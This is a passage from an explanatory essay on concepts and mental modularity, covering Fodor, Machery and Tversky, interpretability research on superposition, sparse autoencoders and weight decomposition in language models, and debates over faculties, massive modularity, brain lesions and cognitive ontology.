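If Fodor is right, BUS is already one of the smallest units of thought, and properties like being large and having wheels matter only for recognising buses. This makes it hard to explain how people learn such concepts. They can learn a complex concept by putting simpler ones together, but they cannot learn BUS that way if it has no simpler parts. Fodor at first concluded that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate, which critics found absurd in the case of CARBURETTOR. He later suggested that people may be born with only a disposition to acquire such a concept after meeting suitable examples.

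### Does "concept" name one kind of thing?

In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that the psychologists' dispute has no winner because their theories are about different things. He defines a concept as a body of knowledge about a category that people keep in long-term memory and use by default when they classify, infer and plan. He claims that for a category such as dogs, a person typically has a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. These store different information, people acquire them in different ways, and different mental processes use them, so psychologists can infer little about one from a discovery about another. The word "concept" would then be like "jade", which names two different minerals, and Machery recommends that psychologists stop using it.

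Some evidence for separate processes comes from amnesia. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire reported in 1993 that amnesic patients could learn to classify patterns of dots about as well as other people, though they were much worse at recognising which patterns they had seen. This suggests that the patients classified by a prototype, without exemplars. But Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed in 1998 that a model which stores only exemplars gives the same results if it assumes that the patients' memories are merely blurred, because classification needs less precise memories than recognition does.

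The other main objection is that the prototype, the exemplars and the theory could be three parts of one concept. Machery replies that parts of a single concept should be coordinated. If someone has two bodies of knowledge that lead to opposite conclusions, and does not treat one as correcting the other, Machery counts them as two concepts. For instance, many people accept that tomatoes are vegetables in one sense but not in another. This test seems too strict by itself, since people also hold inconsistent beliefs, as David Lewis did about the streets of Princeton. Other philosophers, including Daniel Weiskopf, accept that there are several kinds of concept but keep the word "concept", because all of them can combine into thoughts.

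Nicholas Shea develops a similar idea in *Concepts at the Interface* (2024). He distinguishes general-purpose reasoning, which works on any subject, from special-purpose systems that do one job, such as recognising faces or predicting how objects will move. A concept links the two. Suppose the woman wonders whether a double-decker bus could pass under a low railway bridge. She has probably never stored the answer. On Shea's account, when she thinks of the bus and the bridge together, her concepts activate systems that can construct the scene. She can then use the result (the bus would hit the bridge) to conclude that the bus must take another road.

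On this view, concepts are something like Fodor's atoms, since each contributes a label that can combine with any other. The view also explains why thinking of a bus brings so much information with it. The differences that Machery stresses would lie mainly in the information a concept gives access to. Machery could answer that psychologists were trying to explain this information all along. If so, a shared label gives them little common subject. Either way, the label is a unit of reasoning, and the systems behind it presumably represent edges, sizes and movements that the woman has no words for. So a concept could be the smallest unit of reasoning even if the mind also represents smaller things.

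### Features as a list

Psychologists often describe these smaller things as features. Amos Tversky's 1977 theory of similarity is the best-known account of how features might work. Earlier models treated similarity as closeness in a space, which implies that *a* is exactly as similar to *b* as *b* is to *a*. Tversky found that people don't judge similarity that way. When he asked 69 people to choose between two statements, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea".

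In his contrast model, each thing is a set of features. The similarity of *a* to *b* is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B contains the features the two share, A − B contains those only *a* has, and B − A contains those only *b* has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. When people ask how similar *a* is to *b*, they focus on *a*, so α is usually larger than β.

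Suppose a tram and a bus share three features (they carry passengers, follow a route and have a driver). Only the tram runs on rails. Only the bus has rubber tyres, burns diesel and can steer round an obstacle. If every feature counts as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, then

- the similarity of the tram to the bus is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.6;
- the similarity of the bus to the tram is 3 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

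The tram is more like the bus than the bus is like the tram, because the bus has more features of its own. The model also explains why most people in one group judged East and West Germany to be more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while most people in another group judged the two Germanys to be more different. People knew more about the Germanys, so that pair had more shared features and more distinctive ones. People give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity, and to distinctive features when they judge difference.

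The model's weakness is that someone has to supply the list of features. If we add that a tram cannot overtake, its similarity to the bus falls from 1.6 to 0.8, though nothing about trams has changed. Tversky's theory describes what people do with features, but it needs an independent way to establish which ones they use.

### Features as directions

With a neural network, researchers can try to find the features by looking inside. At any layer of a language model, the network's response to a word is a list of numbers, called activations. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is small, has 768 of these numbers at each layer. One can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space with 768 dimensions. The usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. If *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *wᵢ* is its direction, the activations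 are approximately

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A space with 768 dimensions fits at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. A language model presumably tracks far more properties than that, and individual units in such networks often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a minimal example. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, only the first feature is present, and if h is −1, only the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, the same as when neither is present. If each feature independently occurs 5% of the time, this happens once in 400 cases. A decoder that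 treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one is present, its exact strength can be recovered, but if all three are equally strong, they cancel out completely. So superposition works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. This matters for interpreting probes, such as those trained to detect truth, because a linear probe can do badly even when the network has stored the property in a form that a slightly different decoder could read. However, a unit that responds to several things does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles will both affect the same units if their directions are rotated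 away from the coordinate axes.

If a network's features are in superposition, an analyst has to recover more directions than there are dimensions. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the activations of the first from a long list of units, of which only a few may be active at a time. Researchers call these units latents, because it remains to be shown that they match the features the original network uses. The autoencoder turns activations *x* into latent strengths *f*, then adds up the latents' directions to produce a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises

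L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for having too many active latents, and in the original version S(f) is the sum of their strengths. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. The analyst then looks at the texts on which a latent is active and tries to identify what they have in common. This often works, and researchers have found latents for particular chemical elements, for example.

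The analyst must also choose the number of latents. Shi and colleagues mention an autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which about 12 million of the 34 million latents were in use. Neither figure can be taken as a count of the model's features.

### Do autoencoders find the right list?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size (the number of latents) each time, from 768 to 98,304. They also checked one of their methods on two autoencoders for Google's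 Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller one already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity to predict which latents would help. A latent in the larger GPT-2 autoencoder usually helped if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the nearest direction in the smaller one (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

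By this test, 657 of the latents in the 1,536-latent autoencoder were new compared with the 768-latent one. One responded to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller autoencoder made unusually large errors on texts containing the phrase. Adding all the new latents to the smaller autoencoder reduced its overall error by almost 10%. The smaller autoencoders are therefore incomplete, and error was still falling at the largest size tested.

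The other latents in a larger autoencoder mostly repackage information that the smaller one already has. Earlier researchers had noticed that one broad latent often splits into several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues also found latents that resembled two or more of the smaller autoencoder's latents, as if those had merged. They explain why with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, so a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only "blue square".

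The second arrangement scores better under the training formula. Suppose blue and square are directions of length 1 at right angles. Representing a blue square with separate latents requires a strength of 1 for each, so the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so only the penalty differs. Training therefore pushes the larger autoencoder towards nine latents instead of six, even though the network hasn't changed.

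Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the GPT-2 autoencoder with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby divided into sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. A language model given only descriptions of the meta-latents picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an autoencoder of similar size trained directly on GPT-2.

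This is good evidence that the latents of large autoencoders are often not atomic, but there are two reasons for caution about what they consist of. First, the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions on average, and the rest may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. Second, the method cannot easily distinguish a latent made of parts from one that merely resembles several others. Fodor would say that EINSTEIN is associated with SCIENTIST without containing it, and an Einstein direction close to a scientist direction is compatible with that.

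When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match, which suggests that the directions autoencoders find are not arbitrary. An autoencoder's size affects how finely it divides things up, and they recommend choosing a size that suits the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist. Only the network's behaviour could settle whether "blue" or "blue square" is the unit. If altering one blue direction changed the network's output in the same way for squares, circles and triangles, blue would be a reusable part, much as a concept is.

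Later work found that latents in large dictionaries can also fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took texts on which a latent was active, had a language model write similar ones, and checked whether the latent was active on those too. In an autoencoder with about a million latents, they examined 1,347 that had seemed easy to interpret. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges rated most of the new texts that didn't activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals. A latent that appears to mean "harmful requests" may therefore respond to only some of them. On average, latents in wider autoencoders were active on a smaller share of the new texts, though the researchers had to leave out many latents, especially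 in the widest ones.

One cause is that a specific latent can activate in place of a general one in some cases. Some newer autoencoders discourage this by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. Shi and colleagues report that this lowered the score for the problem from 0.49 to 0.05 on a test involving the first letters of words. But this design assumes that features form a hierarchy, so finding a hierarchy is less informative. Shi and colleagues also describe autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values and still scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. An interpretable latent is therefore only modest evidence that the network uses the corresponding feature, and philosophers disagree about whether a feature the network doesn't use should count as a representation.

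### Dividing the weights instead

Activations are the results of a network's computations, and the weights (its adjustable numbers) are what produce them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divide the weights. The smallest pieces in their method are "subcomponents". Each belongs to one table of weights, responds to a single direction in the input and adds to the output along a single direction. In principle, several subcomponents can form a larger component that spans different layers. Bushnaq and colleagues impose four requirements:

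- The components must add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible should matter on any one input.
- The rest must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the network's output.
- Each should be as simple as possible.

The last requirement reflects the idea that a shorter description of a network is a better one. The third does most of the work. For each word, another network estimates the importance *g* of every subcomponent, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

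m = g + (1 − g)r,

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent always stays at full strength. If *g* is 0, its strength can take any value, and the network's output should still hardly change. Some values of *r* are random. An optimisation procedure chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

This discourages the kind of splitting seen in autoencoders. Suppose one part of a network handles the word "it", and a decomposition replaces that part with ten near-copies, each marked as important in a different context. With only the right copy switched on, the output seems correct. But the third requirement allows the other nine to be switched on as well, which would make the combined output far too strong.

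Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used, and on average 205 mattered for any one word. Many had recognisable roles. One responded to forms of "to be", for example, and another to the word "it". The subcomponents capture much of what the model does but also lose a good deal. With only the ones marked as important, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about its level after 12% of its original training.

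The obvious alternatives to the weight-based method are transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does to its input. In a first comparison, the weight-based method added less error than transcoders for the same number of active parts, whichever of three ways the parts were counted. This was partly because Bushnaq and colleagues had trained it to preserve the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer separately. When both were trained for the same goal, the best transcoders were more accurate. However, those transcoders did badly when test conditions differed from training conditions. Some added an error of about 3, while the weight-based method added roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in every condition. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which helps prediction but misrepresents how the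 original network works.

The evidence on splitting is more favourable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above), while the number of transcoder latents used grew roughly in proportion to the number available. When they compared small and large transcoders of one type, 57% of the latents in the small one had more than one close match in the large one. The equivalent figure for subcomponents was 2.7%.

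That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because subcomponents from different runs do not match very closely. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best matches had an average similarity of about 0.5, both in the directions that subcomponents respond to and in the directions they add to. For transcoders trained in the usual way, the average was as high as 0.8. In Leask's terms, the weight-based method has a more stable number of parts but does worse on uniqueness. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the network would need a roughly fixed number of parts, but no single set of parts would be the correct one.

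The third requirement also holds only approximately. A brief search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents found some that changed the model's output moderately, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original. A search 16 times as long found combinations with a divergence of 40, which made the output almost unrelated to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too much to ask, because an adversary can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but they do not know how much robustness is enough. They also say they have no general measure of how simple a component is.

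It is unclear whether the method will work on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one table of weights in each of three models. They showed a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which a different subcomponent was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing subcomponents to change one feature also worked no better than removing random ones. These results are discouraging, but Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and Bushnaq and colleagues designed the method for whole networks and warn that its settings need careful tuning. The method in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the four requirements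 but uses less computing power, because it decomposes only what a network uses on a chosen set of texts.

Cao and colleagues' alternative, which ties each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations, scored between 57% and 68% on the same test, but it did not always divide the network finely enough. In GPT-2 Small, they found a piece that responds to any word following a name, although the mechanism they were studying seems to need something more specific, such as a signal for the word that followed "John".

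## Does the mind divide into faculties or modules?

Besides the concepts and features it represents, a mind presumably has components that perceive, remember and decide. Philosophers traditionally called these components faculties, and cognitive scientists now usually call them modules, meaning specialised subsystems that work largely on their own. The entry on modularity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that both words are ambiguous. Some writers used "the faculty of judgement" to mean just the capacity to judge, while others used it to mean whatever structure gives people that capacity. People can obviously judge, but it doesn't follow that one component is responsible.

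### From faculties to Gall's organs

Aristotle's first list had three faculties: nutrition, perception and mind. Medieval lists typically included perception, imagination, memory, judgement and will. Young's *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century* describes how scholars, purely by speculation, placed imagination in the front cavities of the brain, reason in the middle and memory at the back. These faculties were general-purpose, so a person would use the same memory for faces, words and tunes.

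The anatomist Franz Joseph Gall rejected such lists around 1800. He wanted to explain why people differ in their talents, and everybody has memory and judgement. As a boy he had noticed that children who memorised easily had large, prominent eyes. He came to believe that each talent depends on its own organ in the brain, and that a large organ shows in the shape of the skull. His 27 faculties, listed in York University's *The 27 faculties of Franz Joseph Gall*, include separate memories for people and for words, a talent for architecture and a sense of metaphysics.

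Gall was wrong about skulls, and Young remarks that Gall's method could supply supporting cases but never refute him. His idea of dividing the mind by subject matter lasted longer. Fodor calls Gall's faculties vertical, because each deals with one subject, and the older ones horizontal, because each deals with every subject. One can test the difference, because if memory is horizontal, damage to it should affect memory for faces and words alike.

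The idea of mental faculties went out of fashion in the nineteenth century, partly because of its association with phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Critics also complained that faculties explained nothing, because saying that people reason thanks to a faculty of reason is like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Hufendiek and Wild (2015), in *Faculties and Modularity*, describe how associationists tried to explain memory by how one idea leads to another, without assuming a faculty of memory. Behaviourists later avoided inner powers altogether. The idea of faculties became respectable again after the 1950s, when computers gave researchers a way to specify what a faculty computes and by what steps.

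### Fodor's modules

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, revived Gall's vertical faculties for part of the mind. He did not define a module strictly. He gave nine marks, and counted a system as modular if it has most of them to a considerable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains them roughly as follows:

- *Domain specificity.* The system deals with a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or colours.
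- *Mandatory operation.* People cannot choose to switch it off. An English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
- *Limited central access.* People are aware of the result but not of the steps that led to it.
- *Speed.* It takes half a second or less. People who repeat speech as they hear it lag by about a quarter of a second.
- *Informational encapsulation.* It cannot use most of what the person knows.
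- *Shallow outputs.* It may classify something as a dog or a chair, but not as a proton.
- *Fixed neural architecture.* It has its own brain circuitry.
- *Characteristic breakdowns.* Damage can disable it and leave other abilities almost untouched.
- *Characteristic development.* It matures in a set order and at a set pace, as language does in young children.

Fodor regarded encapsulation as the most important feature of a module, and the Müller-Lyer illusion is the usual illustration. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that spread outward. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to a person who has measured both and knows they are equal. Her visual system does not use this belief, although it is directly relevant to how long the lines are.

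Encapsulation is easily confused with domain specificity. Sperber (2001), in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, separates them by treating domain specificity as a restriction on a system's inputs and encapsulation as a restriction on its database, the information it can consult while it works on an input. A word-recognition system, for example, takes in speech sounds as inputs and consults a store of words as its database.

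Fodor thought that perception and language comprehension were modular but that reasoning was not. Suppose the woman at the bus stop wonders whether her bus will be late. Roadworks, a football match or a friend's remark about a strike could all be relevant, and nobody can say in advance which of her beliefs will matter. She will also prefer a conclusion that fits her beliefs as a whole. No system with a small, fixed database could reason this way. Fodor concluded that cognitive science would have little success with reasoning, because scientists make progress by isolating subsystems and reasoning has none to isolate. His argument relies on a comparison with scientific reasoning, and people at bus stops may consider much less than scientists do. But the argument works as long as people draw on a wide range of beliefs, as they plainly do.

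It is less clear that perception is encapsulated. In one experiment, a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". Listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange, so an expectation about meaning apparently affected what they heard. Similar evidence about vision has often turned out to be weaker than it looked. People estimated that a target was farther away if they had thrown a heavy ball at it than if they had thrown a light one. When other researchers told people to go only by how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared, which suggests that effort had changed their judgement rather than their vision. Some hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari are almost immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which suggests that childhood experience shapes the visual system. That is a problem for the view that vision is innate, but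 it does not show that an adult's beliefs can change how the lines look.

### Massive modularity

Sperber and several evolutionary psychologists argue that reasoning is modular too. On this view, called massive modularity, the mind consists largely or entirely of modules. Sperber suggested that some are as small as a single concept. Others have proposed modules for detecting cheats and for working out what other people think.

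One argument for the view is evolutionary. Our ancestors faced many separate problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, and a specialised device tends to solve its problem faster and more reliably than a general one. Richard Samuels replied that a few general devices with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well. Peter Carruthers, the philosopher who has defended massive modularity in most detail, argues, much as Herbert Simon did in his argument about watchmakers, that natural selection can improve a complex system only if it can change one part without disrupting the rest. But not all biological traits can change separately. The number of lungs an animal has depends on the same developmental processes as the symmetry of its body, and growth in one area of the brain tends to bring growth in others.

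Carruthers also argues from computation. No brain has time to search everything it knows before each decision, so he infers that each mental process must lack access to some of the information. Samuels points out that this doesn't follow, because a process could have access to all the information and still search only a small part of it.

Defenders of massive modularity also have to explain how modules could produce flexible thought. In Sperber's example, someone wakes, sees a wet street and would normally infer that it has rained. If she remembers that the council washes the street on the first of the month, and that today is the first, she won't. Sperber argues that this can happen without a central reasoner. Many modules compete for limited resources, and the fact about street-washing may get them because the date and the wet street both make it more salient. This shows that simple devices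 together could be sensitive to context, but it doesn't explain why the relevant fact should usually be the salient one, which is much of what troubled Fodor. Sperber admits that his proposal is vague.

There is little direct evidence for modules in reasoning. Patients who have trouble reasoning about social exchanges, for instance, usually have other social difficulties too. People who do well on one kind of demanding mental task also tend to do well on others, which would be surprising if each task had its own module. Carruthers can answer that modules share parts, so a good part helps with many tasks, but then the modules are no longer very separate from each other.

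### How weak can the definition get?

Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, accepts that massive modularity would be implausible if "module" had Fodor's meaning. He starts instead from an everyday sense, "isolable functional sub-component". A hi-fi system is modular in this sense because one can buy the tape deck without the CD player. He also weakens encapsulation. Fodor's modules can consult nothing outside their own databases, whereas Carruthers lets a module consult some outside information as long as it cannot consult all of it. Sperber remarks that it is hard to think of a mental device that would fail this test. One of Carruthers's examples is a simple planning module that accepts any belief as input. It takes the animal's strongest desire, looks for a belief about what would satisfy it, and checks whether the animal can do that here and now.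 Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), treat functional specialisation as the central idea and drop Fodor's other requirements.

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2008) argues in *When Weak Modularity Is Robust Enough?* that this makes the thesis nearly trivial. In Robert Cummins's sense of "function", every part that contributes to some capacity of the whole has a function. By that standard a single neuron is a module, and any brain with many working parts is massively modular. One could also count writing with a black pen and writing with a white pen as separate modules, because a black pen is harder to find in the dark. Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, likewise says that a modularity thesis has to claim more than that the mind has many parts.

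Carruthers argues that even his weak notion of a module has content. Personal memory, for example, might turn out not to be something a person can lose while keeping the rest of her mind. This is a fair defence of individual claims about modules, but the general thesis is harder to test. If memory turned out not to be separable, defenders of the thesis could look for modules among the parts of memory. Sperber would also require a module to have its own evolutionary history, which would exclude most trivial cases. Miłkowski objects to defining functions by evolutionary history because this leaves out learned mechanisms.

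Miłkowski's own solution is to require modules to be parts of a nearly decomposable system, in Simon's sense, so that the components of a module interact far more with one another than with those of other modules. He adds that a change in a module must make a detectable difference to what the person can do, which rules out single neurons. Researchers could in principle measure both, so the number of modules in a mind would not depend on how finely a theorist chose to describe it.

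Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the whole debate is a misunderstanding. They distinguish three levels of description, which correspond to Dennett's intentional, design and physical stances. A self who attends, remembers and decides appears only at the intentional level. They argue that Fodor's modules are whatever lies outside the control of that self, so his notion makes no sense at the other levels. Evolutionary psychologists take the design stance and describe mechanisms, so their account has no central self for a module to be independent of. If so, Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists do not contradict each other.

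Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, agrees that people have used "module" inconsistently but rejects Pietraszewski and Wertz's diagnosis. He argues that many evolutionary psychologists also require modules to be domain-specific and that some of their critics dispute this domain specificity, so there is a real disagreement about how many domain-specific mechanisms people have. Pietraszewski and Wertz also seem to be wrong about encapsulation. Sperber's distinction between inputs and a database does not depend on a self, and we can use it to ask how much stored information any mechanism can access. Fodor's claim that some mechanisms can access nearly all of it may be false, but it is also about mechanisms rather than a self.

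### Double dissociation

Because the definitions are so unsettled, much of the argument has relied on evidence from people with brain damage. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and his colleagues described a man known as CK, who could no longer recognise many ordinary objects by sight after a head injury. He recognised faces as well as other people did, as long as the faces were upright. In 1993 Jane McNeil and Elizabeth Warrington had described WJ, who could recognise objects after a series of strokes but could no longer recognise familiar people by their faces. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation. WJ later took up sheep farming and learned to tell individual sheep apart.

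Either patient alone would prove little. If WJ were the only case, faces might simply be harder to recognise than objects, so that mild damage to a single system would affect faces first. The two cases together rule this out. Suppose both abilities depended on one resource, and having more of it never made anyone worse at either task. Then CK must have more of it than WJ, because CK is better with faces, but WJ must also have more of it than CK, because WJ is better with objects. That is impossible, so at least two things must differ between the patients.

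The inference assumes that the two men had similar abilities before their injuries. It also doesn't show what the two things are. David Plaut demonstrated this in 1995 with an artificial neural network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to produce the meanings of written words. One set of connections led from the letters to a rough meaning, and another "cleaned up" the result by pulling it towards a familiar meaning. Damage to the first set caused more errors on abstract words than on concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up connections caused more errors on concrete words. Every word used both sets of connections, so the network had no separate module for either kind of word. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up because they had richer meanings in the model. A psychologist who saw only the errors would have been right that the network had two parts but wrong about what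 they did.

Chance can also produce misleading pairs. If researchers test enough patients with varied damage, a few will do surprisingly badly on one task and a few others on another, and those are the patients researchers write up. The evidence about faces is stronger, because there are several patients of each kind and imaging studies point to an area of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responds strongly to faces. This area also responds to cars and birds in people who are experts on them, so some researchers think it serves visual expertise in general. WJ's case is evidence against that view, since he became an expert at recognising sheep without regaining his ability to recognise faces.

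### Language and reasoning

Language is a good test case for both kinds of modularity. Fodor thought that a module handles language comprehension. Carruthers gave language a larger role, combining the outputs of other modules into a single thought. If he is right, someone who loses language should have trouble combining ideas about different subjects.

Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues locate the brain's language areas separately in each volunteer, by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences and while they read strings of made-up words. This picks out a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. In a 2011 study, these areas responded little or not at all when the same volunteers were given tasks involving arithmetic, music or working memory. Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this work in *Language is primarily a tool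 for communication rather than thought* (2024) and concluded that reasoning does not need the language network. Hope Kean and colleagues (2025) found that volunteers' language areas were also not engaged while they solved logical problems.

Brain scans alone cannot show that a brain area is unnecessary for a task, so researchers also study patients with brain damage. Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported in 2005 on three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men had great trouble with sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "The lion killed the man", but they could subtract either of two numbers from the other and solve sums that contained brackets. Kean and colleagues also found that people with severe aphasia could still solve logical problems.

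Other researchers have found that people with aphasia do worse on some reasoning tests, and the worse their language, the lower their scores. This may be because large strokes damage both the language areas and neighbouring areas used in reasoning. If so, one patient who reasons well without language is better evidence about whether reasoning depends on language than many who have lost both. But all these patients learned to reason while they still had language, so children might need language to develop abilities that adults can keep without it.

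So an adult's language network is quite separate from the systems for arithmetic and logic. This is evidence for domain specificity and against the larger role Carruthers gives language. It doesn't show that the network is innate, or encapsulated in Fodor's sense. The network also doesn't seem to contain a separate module for grammar, because the areas that respond to sentence structure also respond to word meanings.

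### Do psychologists' categories match the brain?

The language network fits a category that people already had, but many other psychological categories match the brain less well. A cognitive ontology is the list of mental entities and processes that exist according to a theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the current dispute over cognitive ontology to a 2005 paper by Cathy Price and Karl Friston. They pointed out that naming pictures, reading braille and judging whether words rhyme can all activate the same region, though psychologists would put these tasks in different categories. Tasks that supposedly involve the same process can also activate different regions. For their main example, a region in the left fusiform gyrus, Price and Friston proposed the broader function of "sensorimotor integration". Critics thought this fitted all the tasks only because it was too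 vague to predict much.

Russell Poldrack showed in 2006 how little one can often infer from an active region. He used a database of brain-imaging comparisons to ask how well activity in Broca's area, traditionally a language area, indicates that a task involves language. The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). If one starts out thinking that language is as likely as not, then after seeing the activity the probability is

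0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69.

This is better than a coin toss, but far from a reliable sign of language.

In 2010, Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 imaging experiments from 11 domains, including vision, language, emotion and reasoning. A typical large region of the cortex was active in nine of the 11 domains. When he divided the cortex into 998 smaller regions, a typical region was still active in more than four domains. Anderson concluded that the brain commonly reuses regions for different purposes, and that new abilities such as reading arise mainly from new combinations of old regions.

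These figures count against Gall's view that each talent has its own organ, and against Fodor's claim that modules have dedicated circuitry. They don't rule out all modules, because two functional modules could share a region, as Anderson accepts. The figures may also exaggerate reuse, because most such studies average over many people whose brains differ in layout. In 2012 Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher examined volunteers one at a time and found two different areas side by side within Broca's area. One responded selectively to language and the other to many kinds of difficult task. Averaging across the volunteers would have made the two areas look like one region with several uses.

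Poldrack responded to the mismatch by using data to revise the categories. In 2010 he, Agatha Lenartowicz and others tested whether a classifier could identify from brain activity which of several kinds of mental control an experiment had studied. It could identify some, such as response inhibition, but could not reliably separate task switching from the rest, which is some reason to doubt that task switching is a distinct process. Poldrack's group later applied the same approach to behaviour, and in 2019 reported giving 522 people dozens of tasks and questionnaires meant to measure self-regulation. Scores on the tasks had almost no relation to answers on the questionnaires, so "self-regulation" probably does not name a single trait. But data alone cannot produce a new ontology, because researchers had already relied on the old categories to label the experiments and choose the tasks.

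Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver argued in 2022 that this circle is hard to escape. Researchers must know which tasks rely on a capacity, such as working memory, to find its mechanism. But they often decide whether two tasks rely on the same capacity by checking whether the tasks rely on the same mechanism. No two brain states are exactly alike, so researchers must also decide which differences between mechanisms matter and where each mechanism ends, which depends on the capacity they are explaining. Francken's 2025 proposal therefore concentrates on tasks, which makes sense because the choice of task often determines the answer before the experiment begins. Someone who thinks of face recognition as a kind of object recognition will design different experiments from someone who thinks it is a separate ability.

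Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Cognitive Ontology* (2023), denies that psychological categories have to match neural ones. He treats a natural kind as a node in a network of causes. It has typical causes and effects, and scientists can use it to explain and predict. Some of those causes lie outside the brain. A vivid image of a childhood picnic is a memory only if it derives from the picnic, and no scan of the present brain could show whether it does. On this account, the mismatch Price and Friston describe is no reason to abandon a category that helps scientists explain and predict.

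Krickel and Goddu would group capacities by shared ancestry instead. Biologists classify a bat's wing with a human arm, even though they do different jobs, because both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor. They classify an insect's wing separately because it doesn't share that origin. Spatial memory in rats and humans could belong together for the same reason as the bat's wing and the arm, and scientists would then have reason to expect discoveries about rats to hold for people. Grouping by ancestry is less useful for reading or arithmetic, which are too recent to have much biological ancestry of their own. Shared ancestry also doesn't guarantee that two parts still work the same way.

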